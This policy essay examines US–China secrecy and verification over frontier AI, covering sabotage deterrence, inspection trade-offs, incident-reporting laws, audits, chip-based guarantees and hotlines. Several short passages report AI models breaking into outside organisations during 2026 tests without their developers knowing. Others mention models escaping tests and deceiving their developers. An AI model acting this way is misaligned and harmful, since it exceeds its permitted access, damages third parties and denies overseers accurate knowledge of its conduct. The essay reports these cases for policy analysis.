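In 2007 Israel concluded that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor, and bombed the site on 6 September. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Since neither government had publicly admitted what was there, President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without looking weak, so Syria's secrecy probably helped to keep the raid from turning into a war.

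The Soviet Union and the United States both had nuclear weapons when Soviet pilots began fighting Americans over Korea in November 1950, in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. US officials knew this but did not publicise it, partly because they feared public pressure to widen the war, as Austin Carson describes in *Secret Wars* (2018).

In both cases the rival already knew the secret. Keeping it from the public made it easier for leaders to back down, and governments can keep this kind of secret while telling each other a great deal in private.

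### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They argue that no state would let a rival build superintelligence to gain dominance, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and have power over everyone else. Each state can therefore expect others to sabotage any such attempt, and has little reason to try.

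Sabotage could begin with spying and move on to secretly spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and later to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this situation because AI projects are so hard to protect. An underground data centre, for example, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

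The arrangement depends on states seeing into one another's projects. A state that can't see a bid for dominance can't stop it, and one that sees too little may attack something harmless. Suppose that one in 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that a state's spies correctly identify 80% of such bids but also wrongly flag 10% of harmless projects. Among 20 projects, they would on average flag 0.8 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects:

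*0.8 / (0.8 + 1.9) ≈ 30%*

If the state sabotaged every project its spies flagged, about 70% of its attacks would be mistakes. This is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections as well as spying. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it followed the rules, without revealing its code. They also want it to be common knowledge that each side is ready to sabotage, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

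Spying on American AI companies may be feasible for now. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. That would leave them vulnerable to the most capable states. But a spy who can watch a project may also be able to steal the model, so the companies and the US government want better security. If they succeed, it will be harder for China to steal American models, but also to tell what American companies are building.

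Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND called the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleading in 2025. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur would have to strike first, against a nuclear-armed rival that had attacked nobody. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see one another's progress clearly enough or agree on how much progress would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the visibility problem by asking for inspections, but a state planning a secret bid for dominance would be the least likely to admit inspectors.

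### What Chinese officials and researchers say about American models

Claude Mythos has worried people in China, where it is unavailable. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, that China promoted open AI to the world while privately fearing this closed American model.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, expressed a similar worry in print in September. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He listed six AI risks, starting with threats to China's political system and ideology.

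In December, after the American companies announced their cryptography findings, Chinese engineers described difficulties in using foreign AI models for security work. Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* reports that many Chinese firms have only restricted access to leading foreign models, and that asking those models about security can lead to identity checks or a suspended account. One industry participant called this a new technological "chokepoint". The article argues that if a handful of foreign models are the best at finding flaws, foreigners in effect decide when China can repair its own systems. It calls for China to build equally good models. Global Times is state-run, so this is probably also a message that the government approves of.

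American officials make the same argument about Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each side presents its own models as protection and the other's as a threat, as Jervis's theory would predict.

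These statements are on record, but the claim that restricted access to Mythos made China build more than it otherwise would have is an inference, because Chinese companies already had commercial reasons to catch up. The claim that such mistrust could end in war is a much bigger inference. There is no public evidence that either government has attacked the other's AI data centres or prepared to.

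### Where the talks between the US and China stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI while continuing to compete. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, according to DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first round in September during trade talks in the United States.

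Later that month, the leaders agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

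In 2026, American AI models broke into outside organisations during tests without their developers' knowledge. If one broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt message through a US-China warning channel could correct them, but only if they believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to send the same message. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

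Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved what the AI recommended.

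The talks haven't stopped either side from taking steps the other resents. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

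### Whether there is an arms race

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. They see neither the level of secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

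They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government sees AI as a race. As in the missile gap, some of those with the best access to information have an interest in making the rival look stronger.

The evidence cited about China comes from what it says and does in public. This is a weakness when the question is whether China has a secret programme, because a government hiding one would probably talk the same way. But China's shortage of chips limits how large a secret programme could be, and the American case for a race also rests mostly on inference.

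The United States and China could end up in an arms race that neither planned. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. American officials would then see their suspicion confirmed and might never learn that they had helped cause the race.

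## Disclosure that does not give away the secrets

If American and Chinese inspectors could visit each other's AI laboratories, neither government would have to guess whether the other was racing. Such visits would be a form of verification, which means checking whether a party keeps its promises without relying on its word. Rival states have seldom allowed verification, even when both would have saved money by arming less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise may also show its rival how to attack it.

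### Why states refuse inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

Suppose that in each short period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and that inspectors detect an unfinished programme with probability τ (tau). The programme costs *k* per period, and the finished weapon is worth *G* more to the cheater than getting caught. *S* is the most the other state can offer as a reward for keeping the promise. The cheater loses that reward if inspectors find the programme or if it succeeds, because a finished weapon is visible. Ignoring discounting over a single period, cheating doesn't pay if:

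*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Let *S* be 20, *G* 100 and *k* 2. Inspectors then need at least a 33% chance of detecting the programme if λ is 10%, and at least an 88% chance if λ is 20%. Suppose that any inspection with more than a 60% chance of success would also expose the state's air defences. A deal is then possible when λ is 10% but not when it is 20%. If inspections revealed only whether the state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

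Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein did this less to deter Iran than because he feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the programmes without learning about his security.

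Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not agree to limit armies or aircraft, partly because Britain didn't want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how countries can check compliance while protecting secrets. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that they couldn't accept them in their own factories. They instead proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but not how the permitted missiles worked. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides accepted that risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI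 Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The paper adds that no comparable instrument exists for AI, because no measurement reliably shows what harm a model might do.

### Whether a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that this trade-off would probably defeat a treaty on AI in general. Armies and businesses use similar models, so inspectors would have to look almost everywhere and would see much that had nothing to do with the treaty. They argue that a ban on developing superintelligence would be easier to check. With current methods, such a project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already see. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, and a state could keep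 its military AI in buildings that inspectors do not visit.

They also think verification could be far from perfect, because even the winner of a race might face a war, lose control of its AI or suffer a coup. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is the chance that its rival holds back, the state should do so too when:

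*10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so p ≥ 1/9*

The state therefore needs to be only about 11% sure of its rival, but this figure depends heavily on the low value given to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would have to be 50% sure, and if it were above 10, no evidence would be enough. A president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" may well put it above 10.

A superintelligence project would also be unlikely to stand out. Katzke and Futerman would aim the treaty at projects developing frontier general-purpose systems, but companies sell those systems to ordinary customers. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are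 working on. This information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Jane Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring technology doesn't always help, because it can also make spying more effective. Daley warns that a rival could use AI to work out a laboratory's schedule of experiments from routine compliance reports. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with stronger models.

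Katzke and Futerman concede that a ban would be harder to check if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. If methods keep improving at the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 10,000 in two years. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most convincing if states agree soon to limit very large training runs and revise the limit often. A treaty limiting what AI systems can do would require much closer inspection.

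Governments would also have to decide how much doubt about compliance to tolerate. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and their data couldn't determine how many inspections were enough. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which one state restricts access for fear of spying and opponents of the deal in the other state use the remaining doubt to demand more access.

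### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Companies and regulators face a milder version of the same problem. A safety framework is a developer's plan for finding and reducing the worst risks from its models, and an incident report describes what went wrong. Neither has to reveal the model's weights or training methods.

Voluntary practice has been uneven. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Laws in three US states and the EU now make some disclosure compulsory, and the White House accord adds voluntary promises:

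| Rule | Dates | Main duties | Does it reach internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes. The framework covers internal use, and the state receives confidential risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes, through the framework |
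| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | Audits could, if they check how a company follows its framework internally |
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | Mostly not, if the company never puts the model on the EU market |
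| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Yes. The controls apply during training |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The three state laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

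California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers internal models in the most detail. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public doesn't see these summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them or the incident reports. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction where they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

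The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and catastrophes that seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of such a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An incident in which a model breaks into another company and copies its data may not count. After the testing incidents of 2026, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

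The penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the regular risk summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them.

Outsiders can't yet judge whether the law works. The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first anonymised summary of incidents on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none so far. There seem to be no public figures on how many incidents companies have reported. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but argues that California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives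 enough information on serious incidents.

In the EU, incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, so the EU's rules may cover some break-ins that California's leave out.

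### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

An auditor can examine a company's confidential records and publish only a conclusion, for example that the company followed its safety framework. An evaluator can do the same after testing an internal model. The weights, code and training methods stay hidden from everyone else. An auditor or evaluator could also tell a rival whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

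The White House accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

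According to a White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for the controls are also due. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards to audit against. Under the accord, auditors report to the board, not to the government or the public, so their findings could stay secret. The accord sets no penalty for companies that break these promises, although it says that turning the steps into law "may make sense".

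Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But the first audits are more than a year away, and the strongest models may be very different by then.

An audit can fail if the company chooses a friendly auditor, edits the findings or limits what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did in the review of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's broader terms for METR show that a company can give more access and still protect its techniques.

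Outsiders also have to trust the auditor to keep secrets. Coe and Vaynman think a trusted third party could in principle remove the trade-off by telling the other side only whether a state was complying. But the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq to spy. China would have similar doubts about even an honest American evaluator, because US agencies might obtain its notes.

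### Protection for staff who report dangers

Employees can learn about a danger months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. The reports go only to people who can investigate them, and the public records law doesn't cover them.

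The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. It excludes contractors, and an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The list of permitted recipients also leaves out reporters and outside evaluators, so these rules alone would not protect an employee for what they told METR.

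Employees may stay silent even if the law protects them, because a lawsuit takes years and they may need another job in the same industry. SB 53 somewhat reduces the risk of speaking up. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information about these reports each year, which may show whether employees use the protection.

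### Chips that prove how developers used them

Rival states could replace some inspectors with hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting each AI chip with a second processor in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could confirm, for example, that a data centre had not carried out a training run above an agreed size. A rival would learn this but not the weights, data or code. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory also provided only narrow information.

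Each state would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and that the device should lock if the two disagree. An international body would also oversee production and examine perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be:

*1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%*

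Secretly training a large model would require many compromised devices, so random checks could help deter it. These checks would do less to prevent theft, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a model's weights. States would also have to register existing powerful chips that lack the extra processor.

Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined state. Daley cites research that reduced unwanted disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but none of the tasks involved a state as the adversary. He notes that scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban before states agreed on one. AI developers may change their methods several times during a similar effort. The hardware would also measure computing power rather than a model's abilities, so it could miss a dangerous model that needed little training.

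### Notifications and hotlines

States that aren't ready to limit AI can still warn each other about accidents. Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and visits, lower the risk that states will misread each other, without limiting arms. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology, but that these measures could come first.

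A warning that a model has escaped from a test can be short and needn't explain how the model was built. The Cold War offers some evidence that such messages help. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty in 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American planes heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done without the message, but it removed an obvious reason for alarm.

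Messages can also get lost. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. An AI hotline would need to reach the people who defend networks, not only diplomats. It also can't help with an incident the sender hasn't noticed, and in 2026 several developers took months to discover what their models had done.

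### Which audiences need which information

The case for disclosure depends on what people can do with the information and how easily it would spread to others. The table compares the audiences:

| Audience | Capability | Technique | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Strong: they need test results and known faults to decide how far to trust a model | Weak: few could use the details | Strong: they need to know which model answered, and about incidents that affect them |
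| Own government | **Most defensible**: officials can prepare defences and keep the details confidential | Mixed: testers may need some details, but every copy is something to steal | Strong: officials can warn victims and investigate |
| Public | Strong for general abilities, weak for details that would help attackers | Weak: anything public also reaches rivals | Strong, once the victims have had a warning |
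| Allies | Strong: they use much of the same software and need time to repair it | Weak: each recipient adds a risk of leaks | Strong if incidents affect them or they take part in testing |
| Rivals | Mixed: it may calm fears or make a close race more reckless | **Least defensible**: they could use it to catch up | Strong for accidents, and for proof of restraint if both sides provide it |

Telling the government what a model can do is the easiest disclosure to defend, because officials can act on that information without seeing how the model works. The main objection is that they may misuse it, for instance to favour one company, so a legislature or court needs some way to check them. A confidential briefing also does not help a hospital unless officials pass on a warning it can use.

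Secrecy about techniques has exceptions too. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, outside evaluators need to know that, even if competitors don't. A developer might also give rivals a method for detecting deception in models, since a disaster at another company could harm everyone. The developer would first have to check that the method didn't help rivals build more capable models.
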